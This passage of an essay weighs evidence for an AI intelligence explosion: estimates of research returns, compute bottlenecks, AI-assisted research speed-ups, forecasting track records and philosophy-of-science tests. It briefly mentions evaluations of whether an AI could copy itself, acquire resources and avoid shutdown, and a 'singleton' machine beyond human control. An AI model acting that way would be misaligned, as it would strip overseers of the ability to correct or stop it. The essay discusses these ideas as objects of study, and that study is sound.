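The last figure is the roughest. Eth and Davidson divided a typical improvement of 28% a year by 7% a year, roughly how fast the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates had grown.

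They thought the estimates were too low in one respect, because they mostly leave out improvements made to a system after its main training run and new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. They guessed that each of these might as much as double r, and settled on a range of about 1 to 4. They cut this to between 0.5 and 2 because the estimates come from years when computing power was growing, while the hypothesis concerns progress on fixed hardware. These adjustments are as large as the estimates and rest mostly on judgement. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is in the middle of the final range, so the range favours neither answer.

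Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, who measured research effort by the number of papers in each field. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals run from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, from 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

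Ho and Whitfill don't trust these numbers much. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. If the number of researchers left out grew more slowly than the number counted, total effort grew more slowly than the count suggests, and the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of improvement in software quality, not a yearly record, so they had to assume steady progress.

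They also had doubts about the growth equation. It sets no limit on how many people can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also counts researchers regardless of their ability, although a vast number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably discover very little. Chan and colleagues add that the estimates concern the computing needed to train an AI system, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on the computing needed to run the system.

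### A calculation from company data

Ho and Whitfill also calculated r from data on OpenAI since late 2022. They used continuous growth rates, so a rate of 1.1 means a quantity roughly triples each year.

- Software efficiency grew at 1.1, or about 3 times a year.
- Computing power grew at 1.3, or about 3.7 times a year.
- Staff grew at 0.85, or about 2.3 times a year.
- Compute made up about 0.67 of research spending. This was a guess, and they thought anything from 0.59 to 0.75 plausible.

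In the growth equation, software improves at a steady rate only if the extra research effort exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. That happens when λ times the growth of effort equals β times the growth of software. So r, which is λ/β, equals the growth of software divided by the growth of effort:

growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive the same formula and explain why spending shares are the right weights. A company that wants the most research for its money keeps shifting its budget until an extra dollar spent on computers adds as much research as an extra dollar spent on staff. Each input's share of the budget then equals its effect on research effort.

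The inputs are so rough that an r of 0.96 is too close to 1 to show whether the true value is above or below it. If compute stays fixed, only labour's 0.33 share in the Cobb-Douglas formula contributes to the feedback loop, which lowers r to about 0.3 (0.33 × 0.96), far below the threshold of 1. The same correction would reduce the central estimates based on paper counts to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Faster software progress would not be enough by itself to sustain the loop. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, r would be about 2.0, but holding compute fixed would lower it to about 0.7. The loop would still slow down unless compute made up less than about 53% of research spending. The company figures therefore count against a long explosion on fixed hardware, but only if the Cobb-Douglas formula describes AI research well.

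### Can labour replace research compute?

When Epoch researchers raised the compute objection, nobody had a good estimate of how easily compute and research labor can replace each other. The researchers acknowledge this in a passage quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily one replaces the other from the spending of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

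Their method uses price changes. Suppose a café can only sell sandwiches with one slice of ham and two slices of bread. If bread becomes cheaper, the café doesn't use more bread per sandwich, so ham takes up a larger share of its budget. If customers accepted extra bread in place of ham, the café would buy more bread, and ham's share would fall. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is above 1, the inputs replace each other easily and ρ in the formula from the last section is positive. When it is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input limits output.

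Computing became much cheaper over the period, while wages changed far less. The companies bought so much more computing that staff's share of their budgets did not rise. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from this, which would mean that labour can easily replace compute.

They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Those runs grew so much that such experiments became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies responded by spending more on compute per employee, as they would if they had no substitute for large experiments. The estimated elasticity was now −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

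The same records therefore support opposite answers, depending on whether researchers are assumed to buy computation or large experiments. Whitfill and Wu preferred the version with large experiments but did not change their views greatly. They had data on only four companies, and the headcounts included staff who do no research. They also applied a single figure for the split between research and training compute, from OpenAI in 2024, to every company and year. In the version with large experiments, using the same split throughout comes close to assuming that the number of experiments never changed, so better data could overturn the result.

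### Experiments

Experiments can separate causes that are mixed together in historical records. Hans Gundlach and colleagues report small-scale experiments of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Epoch AI discusses in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). They trained language models using the LSTM, an older design, and the transformer, which today's systems use. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10¹⁵ training calculations, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶.

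Some inventions improve efficiency more on bigger computers, so measured software efficiency rises when companies buy bigger computers, even if nobody has invented anything new. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gain since the LSTM came from two innovations of this kind. If that is right, researchers have been getting credit for gains that came partly from hardware, and r on fixed hardware is lower than the historical estimates. But the finding relies on extrapolating five orders of magnitude, from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸ calculations to models trained with about 10²³.

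Another reason for caution, according to Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers may have looked for ideas that work at large scale because they knew bigger computers were coming. On fixed hardware they would look for different ideas, and nobody knows how many they would find.

Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI essay, also thinks earlier estimates of r assumed too slow a rate of software progress. They used about 3 times a year, but his best guess is now 10 times, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. That correction would raise r considerably, while the dependence on scale would lower it. On balance, he now thinks a software-driven explosion is less likely than he did before. He gave about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain within a year, within the 10 to 40% range that Davidson gave for a similar event.

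Ho and Whitfill want researchers to measure how much progress comes from better data and how well small experiments predict large ones. They also suggest randomly assigning research teams different compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Only a few companies could afford such a trial at the largest scale, so Cunningham and colleagues propose cheaper versions. One replaces the human teams with AI agents. Another asks managers to guess, from their experience making such decisions, how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the compute, or double both.

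Researchers have also begun to run small-scale versions of the self-improvement loop. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a test in which AI research agents improve themselves in repeated rounds. To succeed, a run has to produce several improvements, since a single one could be luck, and these have to carry over to tasks that weren't used to select them. Each agent gets the same budget in the evaluation, so that the effect of extra computing isn't mistaken for a better method. The test also compares the final agents with a strong agent that people developed.

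These conditions are sensible, but a loop could meet all of them and still slow down. If each improvement took twice as long to find as the last, the run would still produce several useful improvements. A test of the explosion hypothesis also has to measure how the time and effort per improvement change from round to round.

### How much faster is AI research now?

METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much more value they produced around March 2026 because they had AI tools. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the answers correspond to a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about 4 times when using its model Claude Mythos Preview. The amount of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.

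These figures differ partly because they measure different things. In a note on Anthropic's figures, METR (2026) points out that AI may use more than twice as many lines of code as a person for the same job. People may also produce some code more than 20 times faster, but this is code they would not have bothered to write before, and it may be only 5 to 20% as valuable as normal code. Anthropic put the overall effect on its research and development at "well short of" 2 times.

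Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members to judge whether its model Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic did this because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model.

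Even a reliable figure for how much faster individual researchers work would not give the speed of research as a whole, because experiments still take time and compute. METR guesses that overall progress will double once researchers work about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a figure of around 5 times, and about 8 as its interpretation of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about 40 times.

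Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, if labour has a share s in research effort and researchers become n times as fast, effort rises by a factor of nˢ. For each guess, the table gives the implied value of s, which is the value that makes this factor equal to 2. This ignores small differences in how the four define a speed-up.

| Estimate by | Researcher speed-up that doubles overall progress | Implied share of labour |
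| --- | --- | --- |
| METR | 3.5 | 55% |
| Redwood Research | 5 | 43% |
| AI Futures Project | 8 | 33% |
| Anthropic | 40 | 19% |

The disagreement is therefore largely the same one about labour and compute. Until somebody measures how the two are related, the overall speed-up will remain uncertain by a large factor, even if we know exactly how much faster each researcher works.

Tests of what AI systems can do have also had mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce published results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time.

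Other results are less impressive. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but that the models solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days, and that models that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive in real work. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues cite, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra found weaknesses in how AI systems carry out research and in their "taste", or judgement about which ideas and results are good.

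That last weakness matters for the loop, because a system that can't recognise better work will have trouble choosing which of its own improvements to keep. It should matter less where a computer can check the result, for example by timing a program to see if it runs faster. The models may therefore greatly speed up some parts of AI research while people still have to judge the rest.

### Does the loop sustain itself yet?

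Cunningham and colleagues combine several of these measurements into a test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes research more productive by some percentage.
2. More research makes software more efficient. Software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so they take the return to research to be about 1.
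3. More efficient software leads to better models. Going by past training runs, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
4. The loop sustains itself if one point of improvement leads to more than one further point. With a return of 1, research productivity has to rise by about 15% for each point.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI when the earlier model came out, so if the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They conclude that the loop is getting stronger but does not yet sustain itself. Yudkowsky's k is roughly 0.6, meaning that each point leads to about 0.6 of another.

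This is the most direct attempt so far to test the central premise, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho now thinks, the return to research is about 2 and k is about 1.2, which is above the threshold. If labour accounts for only a third of research effort, a fourfold gain for researchers raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6, and with the original return of 1, k falls to about 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would also lower k.

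An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole gain came in the last 8 points, productivity rose by about 19% for each of them, which would exceed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want companies to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, how fast their software improves, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. With those records, others could repeat the calculation every few months and see whether k is approaching 1.

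### What fast progress is evidence for

Rapid progress in AI, which people often cite as evidence for an intelligence explosion, supports that hypothesis only over alternatives that made such progress less likely. Suppose one person expects an explosion, another expects fast, steady progress for as long as companies keep buying computers, and both gave an 80% probability to the gains of the past two years. Those gains don't favour either view over the other, but they favour both by a factor of eight over the view of somebody who expected AI to stall and gave such gains only 10%.

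Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, took a view of the second kind in *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), predicting that AI would "make a ton of progress, but it will not be an obvious acceleration". In his account, AI companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and pay for practice data that look almost identical to the tests, so a sharp rise in a score within a year is better evidence of where a company put its effort than of how fast AI is improving in general. He also thought AI research would not become a self-sustaining loop, because progress depended too closely on growing compute.

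AI systems now prove theorems that people had tried and failed to prove for decades. This counts against Lambert's expectation that no system would be intelligent enough to cause "seismic shifts" in a field. But computers can check answers in mathematics, and Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in fields where that is possible. They warn that it could stay confined to those fields. Success in mathematics also doesn't show that AI progress speeds up further AI progress.

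Lambert also suggested watching where companies put their computers. He argued that a strong feedback loop in research would lead them to use their computers for research rather than for serving customers, but he expected research's share to fall. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI finds AI labour far more useful for research than it did, but the figure covers only how compute is divided within research, so it doesn't settle Lambert's prediction.

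The shape of progress could distinguish the two views better than its speed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's estimates of its own trend on the capabilities index. If the trend bends at the release of Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it bends at Opus 4.6, only two months before Mythos Preview, it sped up from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The two estimates differ so much because one unusually strong model accounts for much of the acceleration. A sustained loop should produce a series of such jumps that more compute and staff can't explain.

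In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus checked economic data for signs of an approaching singularity. He reasoned that if computers could replace other inputs well enough to produce runaway growth, the signs would include accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital. Capital's share had been rising, but most of the other signs were absent, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

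Nordhaus's tests are valuable because they can be stated in advance and can come back negative, but they would probably detect an explosion in AI research late. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI software could accelerate without a matching change in the economy if the new abilities mainly help with writing better AI software. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. In the same period, AI systems took over much of the programming at AI companies. A negative result on Nordhaus's tests is therefore evidence against an economic explosion already under way, but much weaker evidence against one that begins inside a few companies.

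### Forecasts with a date

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for a near-term question they disagreed on. Both thought AI would eventually transform the world very quickly, but Christiano expected a smoother path with more warning. In late 2021 they settled on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

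In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Yudkowsky had given this about twice the probability that Paul Christiano had, so the result favours his view by a factor of about two. That is weak evidence about the path to powerful AI, and hardly any evidence about whether explosive change will come, since both men expected it eventually. They had to search for some time to find even this much disagreement about the near future.

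The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic search in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with strong track records. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants then looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the participants expected the answer to close the gap between the groups by about one percentage point out of 20.

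So the two groups could agree on nearly everything that will happen by 2030 and still disagree about 2100. They were forecasting catastrophe, which also depends on whether people can control advanced AI, so an intelligence explosion may be easier to test in advance. In August 2025, for example, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the experts gave this a 20% chance and the forecasters 8%. This question bears more directly on the hypothesis than a benchmark score does, because it concerns acceleration, though heavier spending on computers could also triple the growth rate.

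The best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, AI agents become good enough at programming and then at research to make AI progress many times faster during 2027. The group later graded its own predictions for 2025 and concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions had held up.

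That is a respectable result for such a specific forecast, but it covers only the part of the scenario before the explosion. Lambert, who wrote his essay to explain why he didn't believe *AI 2027*, also expected AI to become much more reliable at programming. The two forecasts differ most about what happens once AI agents do the research themselves.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and experienced forecasters estimated the risk of extinction and predicted AI progress over the next few years. Both groups underestimated that progress. Their forecasts for MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, were too low, and they gave a low probability to an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts were more accurate than the forecasters.

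This record should lower our confidence in anyone who dismisses an explosion because they expect AI progress to be slow. It also suggests that skill at forecasting elections and wars doesn't carry over well to AI. But the errors probably had a common cause, since forecasters who underestimated AI in general would be wrong about all of these questions, so the comparison is closer to one large test than to several separate ones.

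An accurate short-term forecast supports a long-term one only if both rely on the same premises. Someone can predict next year's benchmark scores by extending the current trend, without any view about r or about what happens when AI systems do all the research. An intelligence explosion would depart from that trend. The most accurate forecasters have shown that they understand the trend, but not yet that they know whether or when it will bend upwards.

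Forecasters could make their short-term predictions more informative by publishing the compute and staff numbers they assume. When the forecast date arrived, others could substitute the real numbers, as Hausfather and colleagues did with the forcing in old climate projections, and check whether AI had improved faster than the extra resources explain. Forecasters who expect an explosion, unlike those who expect Lambert's steady progress, should predict a growing gap between the actual improvement and the improvement that resources explain.

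## Does the youth of a field excuse weak evidence?

The estimates of r and the forecasters' records do not settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming. In 2013, Häggström attributed the weak evidence to the subject's youth. In *No nonsense*, he accepted that climate projections have far stronger support than any claim about an intelligence explosion, but added that the youth of the area "does not make it unscientific".

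A young field's conclusions have less support than an established field's, so people should believe them less firmly, but that is no reason to call the field unscientific. In the comments, Häggström called research on the subject "still very poor compared to more established sciences". He didn't argue that the field's youth makes up for missing evidence, or that the evidence is sure to arrive.

"Young" describes the research better than the idea. Few people were studying Good's argument in 2013, although he had published it half a century earlier.

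### Missing data and missing time

Sumpter attributed climate science's lead to data rather than thinking time, but time and data are hard to separate. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5 to 6°C. Charles Keeling didn't begin his continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air until 1958. Anyone assessing the field in 1930 would have found a bold calculation but few measurements. As Sumpter said, thinking alone didn't close the gap, but collecting the readings took time, and the theory gave people a reason to collect them.

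How far a field's youth excuses weak evidence depends on why better evidence is missing. Failing to find your keys at home is a much better reason to think you left them at work if you have searched the whole house than if you have searched one room. In 2013 the most useful data on an intelligence explosion didn't exist yet, because AI systems did almost no AI research and nobody could measure how much they sped it up.

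A field's youth becomes a weaker excuse for missing evidence as the field ages. Suppose a theory starts with a 50% probability. If it is true, there is a 20% chance that researchers will confirm one of its surprising predictions within ten years, and an 80% chance that they will do so within fifty. If it is false, they never will. Ten years without a success then lower its probability to 44%, and fifty years lower it to 17%. If the field were so young that no success could be expected yet, the probability would stay at 50%. Only years of serious research count, so the half-century between Good's paper and the blog exchange counts as far fewer than fifty years.

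### Do high stakes justify theorising early?

AlphaCeph, the commenter who wanted an exception to the norm against grand theorising, thought the first machine smarter than people could probably go through an intelligence explosion and become a "singleton", a single power with no rivals. By then it would be too late for people to start working out how to control the machine.

This argument justifies studying whether an explosion is probable by assuming that it is. It is less circular than it looks, because even a modest probability would justify the study when so much is at stake. But the same argument can be made for any imagined disaster that is big enough, and nobody can study them all. Some evidence is therefore needed at the start, if only to choose which ones to study.

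Sumpter also said he knew of no example in science where this kind of modelling had worked without a good base of data. Theorists can still be useful before the data arrive if they work out what others should measure. Yudkowsky's 2013 request that people write down their assumed returns as curves was useful because researchers later estimated some of those returns, but it gave no evidence for any particular curve.

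### Karlsson's warning signs

Some critics suspect that the field's problem isn't its youth. Lilienfeld and Landfield (2008), in *Science and Pseudoscience in Law Enforcement*, gave police officers ten warning signs of pseudoscience. They thought that science and pseudoscience probably differ in degree, and that the difference lies in how people treat evidence, especially unwelcome evidence, rather than in what they study. Even extrasensory perception could be a scientific subject if its researchers accepted well-replicated negative results.

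Writing on Debunking Denialism in 2016, Karlsson applied the signs to the topics of *Here Be Dragons*. He concluded that several were "almost certainly pseudoscience", including cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later), uploading minds to computers, and manufacturing with self-replicating nanobots. He was much less sure about artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can think roughly as broadly as people. He couldn't say to what extent it was pseudoscience or "prescience", something that might still grow into a science, and he expected its status to stay borderline for quite some time. He mentioned the intelligence explosion only once, in a list of topics whose supporters reverse the burden of proof.

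His best examples of ad hoc defences come from cryonics and nanobots:

- **Cryonics.** Ice crystals kill cells, so supporters propose replacing the water in the body with a protective chemical. Karlsson objects that the chemical would fix the brain in a state in which it could never work again. Supporters point to bacteria and kidneys that survive freezing. He answers that most of the bacteria die, and that a kidney consists of many copies of one unit, so it can lose some of them.
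- **Nanobots.** A machine that placed a billion atoms a second would still take far too long to build anything of useful size. Supporters propose machines that copy themselves. When critics object to those, supporters suggest that enzymes could do the work, but enzymes need water and can do only a limited range of things.

Cryonics and nanobots have nothing to do with AI, so his verdicts on them don't apply to the intelligence explosion. Someone could reject both and still think that better AI speeds up AI research.

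A few of the signs fit badly even where Karlsson applies them. His evidence that the field doesn't correct itself is that people still defended the Doomsday Argument decades after its invention. This argument tries to estimate when humanity will end from the number of people born so far. But Häggström wrote a whole chapter attacking it, and Karlsson praises that chapter in his final post on Debunking Denialism. Karlsson also counts Häggström's citing of David Hume on ethics as an appeal to tradition.

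The table lists the signs as Karlsson gives them and how well each fits the study of intelligence explosions in 2026.

| Warning sign | Karlsson's example in 2016 | Does it fit in 2026? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfalsifiable claims and ad hoc defences | Cryonics, nanobots | Partly. Many claims are now falsifiable, but some forecasters keep moving their dates. |
| Little interest in peer review | Blogs, books, think-tank reports | Yes. Most estimates appear in reports by companies and research groups. |
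| No self-correction | The Doomsday Argument | Mostly no. Ho, for example, revised his estimate of software progress and now thinks an explosion less likely. |
| Reliance on anecdotes | Support from famous people such as Stephen Hawking | Partly. Companies still rely on what their staff say about their own productivity. |
| Extraordinary claims without matching evidence | Uploading, teleportation, superintelligent robots | Yes for machines far beyond human ability, less so for a short burst of fast progress. |
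| Appeals to tradition | Hume on ethics | No. |
| Reversed burden of proof | Cryonics, general AI, the intelligence explosion | Sometimes, and among sceptics too. |
| Little connection to other science | Uploading and neuroscience | No. The main models come from economics. |
| Hypertechnical language | "Coherent extrapolated volition" | A little. Most of the terms now have definitions in other fields. |

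Karlsson's complaint about peer review still applies the most. Thorstad and Nordhaus published in academic journals, but both are sceptics, and most of the work that supports the explosion hypothesis has come out elsewhere. Part of the reason is that a journal can take a year to publish an estimate that is out of date in six months. Secrecy does more harm than the lack of journal publication, because when a company redacts evidence, as Anthropic has done, outsiders can't check it.

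Lilienfeld and Landfield also name a sign missing from Karlsson's list: the absence of safeguards against confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only evidence that fits what one already believes. This sign may be the most important one for forecasters. Their record on it is mixed but improving. The group behind *AI 2027* graded its own predictions, and the Forecasting Research Institute got worried people and sceptics to agree in advance on what would change their minds.

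We can't conclude much from counting signs of pseudoscience, since Lilienfeld and Landfield offer them only as probabilistic indicators, and Karlsson accepts that some sciences show a few. The signs also describe a field at one moment. To judge whether youth explains a field's weak evidence, we need to know how fields change as they mature.

### Kuhn on fields that have not matured

*Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, collected the main positions on this question in 1970. One was that of Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, who held that scientists in a mature field share a framework, or "paradigm", and spend most of their time solving puzzles within it instead of arguing about foundations.

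Kuhn called fields "proto-sciences" if they made testable claims but had no framework of this kind. His examples were chemistry and electricity before the mid-eighteenth century, the study of heredity before the mid-nineteenth, and many of the social sciences in his own day. People in such fields constantly criticise each other and keep starting afresh. Kuhn thought this was necessary but didn't produce steady progress.

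He gave four conditions for maturity:

1. People in the field make concrete predictions about some range of natural events.
2. For some interesting part of that range, the predictions succeed consistently. Ancient astronomers always placed the planets within known limits of error. Astrologers, apart from a few matters such as the tides, couldn't say in advance which of their predictions would come true.
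3. A theory justifies the methods of prediction, explains why their success is limited, and suggests how to improve them.
4. Improving them is hard enough to challenge very talented people.

Researchers who study the intelligence explosion meet the first condition and surely the fourth. They don't yet meet the second, because nobody has a record of consistently predicting how much AI speeds up AI research. The third is a problem because they lack what a mature field would have, a theory with a record of successful predictions. People who extend trends in benchmark scores sometimes predict well, but they don't need a theory of the feedback loop to do so. The growth equation is such a theory, but hardly any successful predictions support it.

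By Kuhn's standard, the study of intelligence explosions is a proto-science. That supports Häggström's claim that immaturity doesn't put a subject beyond science, but it gives little reason to expect this one to mature. Kuhn said he had no recipe for turning a proto-science into a science, and he warned social scientists against thinking they could do it by agreeing on fundamentals and then turning to puzzles. Even if everyone who studies intelligence explosions adopted the same equation, the field would be no closer to meeting the second condition.

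### A test from Lakatos

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought it was a mistake to judge a single theory at a single moment. In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (Lakatos, 1973), he proposed judging research programmes, which people develop over many years. A programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravity. The belt held everything else that went into a prediction, such as how the atmosphere bends light.

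Supporters of every programme adjust its belt of auxiliary assumptions when facts don't fit, so Lakatos judged programmes by what the adjustments achieve. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something new and unexpected, and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if its supporters only alter it to catch up with known facts. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which came back after both men had died. Marxists had predicted that the working class would grow poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrial country. When neither happened, they explained the first failure with a theory of imperialism and also explained why the revolution had come in backward Russia. Lakatos could think of no surprising Marxist prediction that had succeeded.

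A rescue can look just as desperate and still be progressive. In the 1920s, physicists found that energy seemed to go missing when certain atomic nuclei decayed, and Niels Bohr was ready to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli proposed instead that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried the energy away. According to Lakatos, in Lakatos and Musgrave, this implied that the energies of the electrons from such decays must have a sharp upper limit, which was still an unsettled question. Experiments soon supported the limit, though physicists didn't detect the particle itself until 1956.

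Lakatos was lenient towards new programmes. He thought they might take decades to get going, and that people should shelter them from powerful rivals for a while. A new programme might only explain old facts in a new way at first. He even thought it honest to stick with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as its supporters kept a public record of its failures.

Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, pointed out that this standard has no force without a time limit, because supporters of a failing programme can always say that it will succeed soon. But any limit would be arbitrary. Feyerabend asked, in effect, why people who may wait ten years should not wait eleven.

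One partial answer is to count revisions instead of years. Each time supporters change a theory, they can say what else should be true if the change is right, and they can do this in a new field as well as in an old one. Checking takes time, so youth excuses a field for having few successes so far, but it doesn't excuse a series of revisions that predicted nothing new, or a series of new predictions that all failed. Feyerabend could still ask how long such a series must be, but supporters can't lengthen it just by waiting.

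### Four fields that were once short of evidence

The idea that matter consists of atoms is more than two thousand years old, but Norton points out that for most of that time it was only a plausible speculation. Its supporters had to say that atoms were too small to detect. Norton thinks this was a real weakness, but that it would have been clumsy to class atomism with belief in the spirits of nineteenth-century séances.

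For decades the atomic theory of heat lagged behind a rival that described heat without mentioning atoms. In 1905 Albert Einstein worked out how far a tiny grain in water should wander as molecules hit it. The typical distance should grow with the square root of the time, so the grain gets twice as far in four minutes as in one. Jean Perrin confirmed the prediction a few years later. People had watched such grains jiggle for nearly a century, but they had tried to measure the grains' speed, which was the wrong quantity. This counts against Sumpter's view that good data must come first, though Einstein had a well-developed theory of heat to work from.

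Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had since drifted apart. His evidence included matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the South Atlantic. But the forces he suggested were much too weak to push continents through the ocean floor, and his estimates of how fast the continents moved were at least a hundred times too high. Most geologists rejected the idea for half a century.

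In the 1960s, geologists revised Wegener's hypothesis of continental drift. They proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and carries the continents apart. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, so if they were right, the magnetic stripes in the rock on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Surveys had found this pattern by 1966. Wegener's critics had been right to reject his mechanism, but the continents do move. The revision settled the matter because it implied something new that geologists could check.

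In 1964 the biologist George Gaylord Simpson mocked exobiology, the new study of life beyond the Earth, as a "science" that "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists" (*This View of Life*, quoted by Today in Science History). He also compared the search for such life to a gamble and "a wild spree", in a passage quoted by the science writer David Darling. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand replied in 2005 that the field covers more than extraterrestrial life, and that even if it didn't, many physicists and astronomers would find Simpson's complaint bizarre (quoted in *Wallace, Simpson, and the irresistible charm of evolution*). Astrophysicists, for example, studied black holes for decades before they had good evidence that any existed.

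Simpson also argued that even if life had arisen elsewhere, it was unlikely to have developed as it did on Earth, because our species depended on a long chain of particular causes. That is a biological argument about the subject he was mocking. Some critics of the intelligence explosion similarly call it unscientific and then give reasons why it won't happen.

Simpson's sentence is still true sixty years later, because nobody has confirmed a case of life beyond the Earth. But astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars, where they knew of none in 1964, and spacecraft have found signs of oceans under the ice of several moons. These discoveries support some premises of the case for life elsewhere, but they don't show that life begins easily on a suitable planet. That premise matters most, and nobody has managed to test it.

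**Parapsychology.** Textbooks mostly cover young fields that succeeded, so this list should include one that failed. The study of telepathy and similar powers also had respectable beginnings. The physicist William Barrett helped to found the Society for Psychical Research in London in 1882, and later researchers ran laboratory experiments, used statistics and started their own journals. Their early results were promising. But Lilienfeld and Landfield count about 150 years of failed attempts to repeat such results, while many parapsychologists still call the evidence promising or even conclusive.

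Some parapsychologists have explained the failures by suggesting that a sceptical experimenter suppresses the effect. If so, believers will keep getting results that sceptics can't repeat. But careless experiments by believers would produce the same pattern, so this explanation gives no new reason to think the powers are real. In 1890 a parapsychologist could fairly have said that the evidence was weak because the field was young. An atomist could have said the same, and nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the state of the field at the time.

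### From 2013 to 2026

The hard core of the intelligence explosion hypothesis is the idea that better AI speeds up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating. Dates, values for the returns and assumptions about computers belong to the protective belt.

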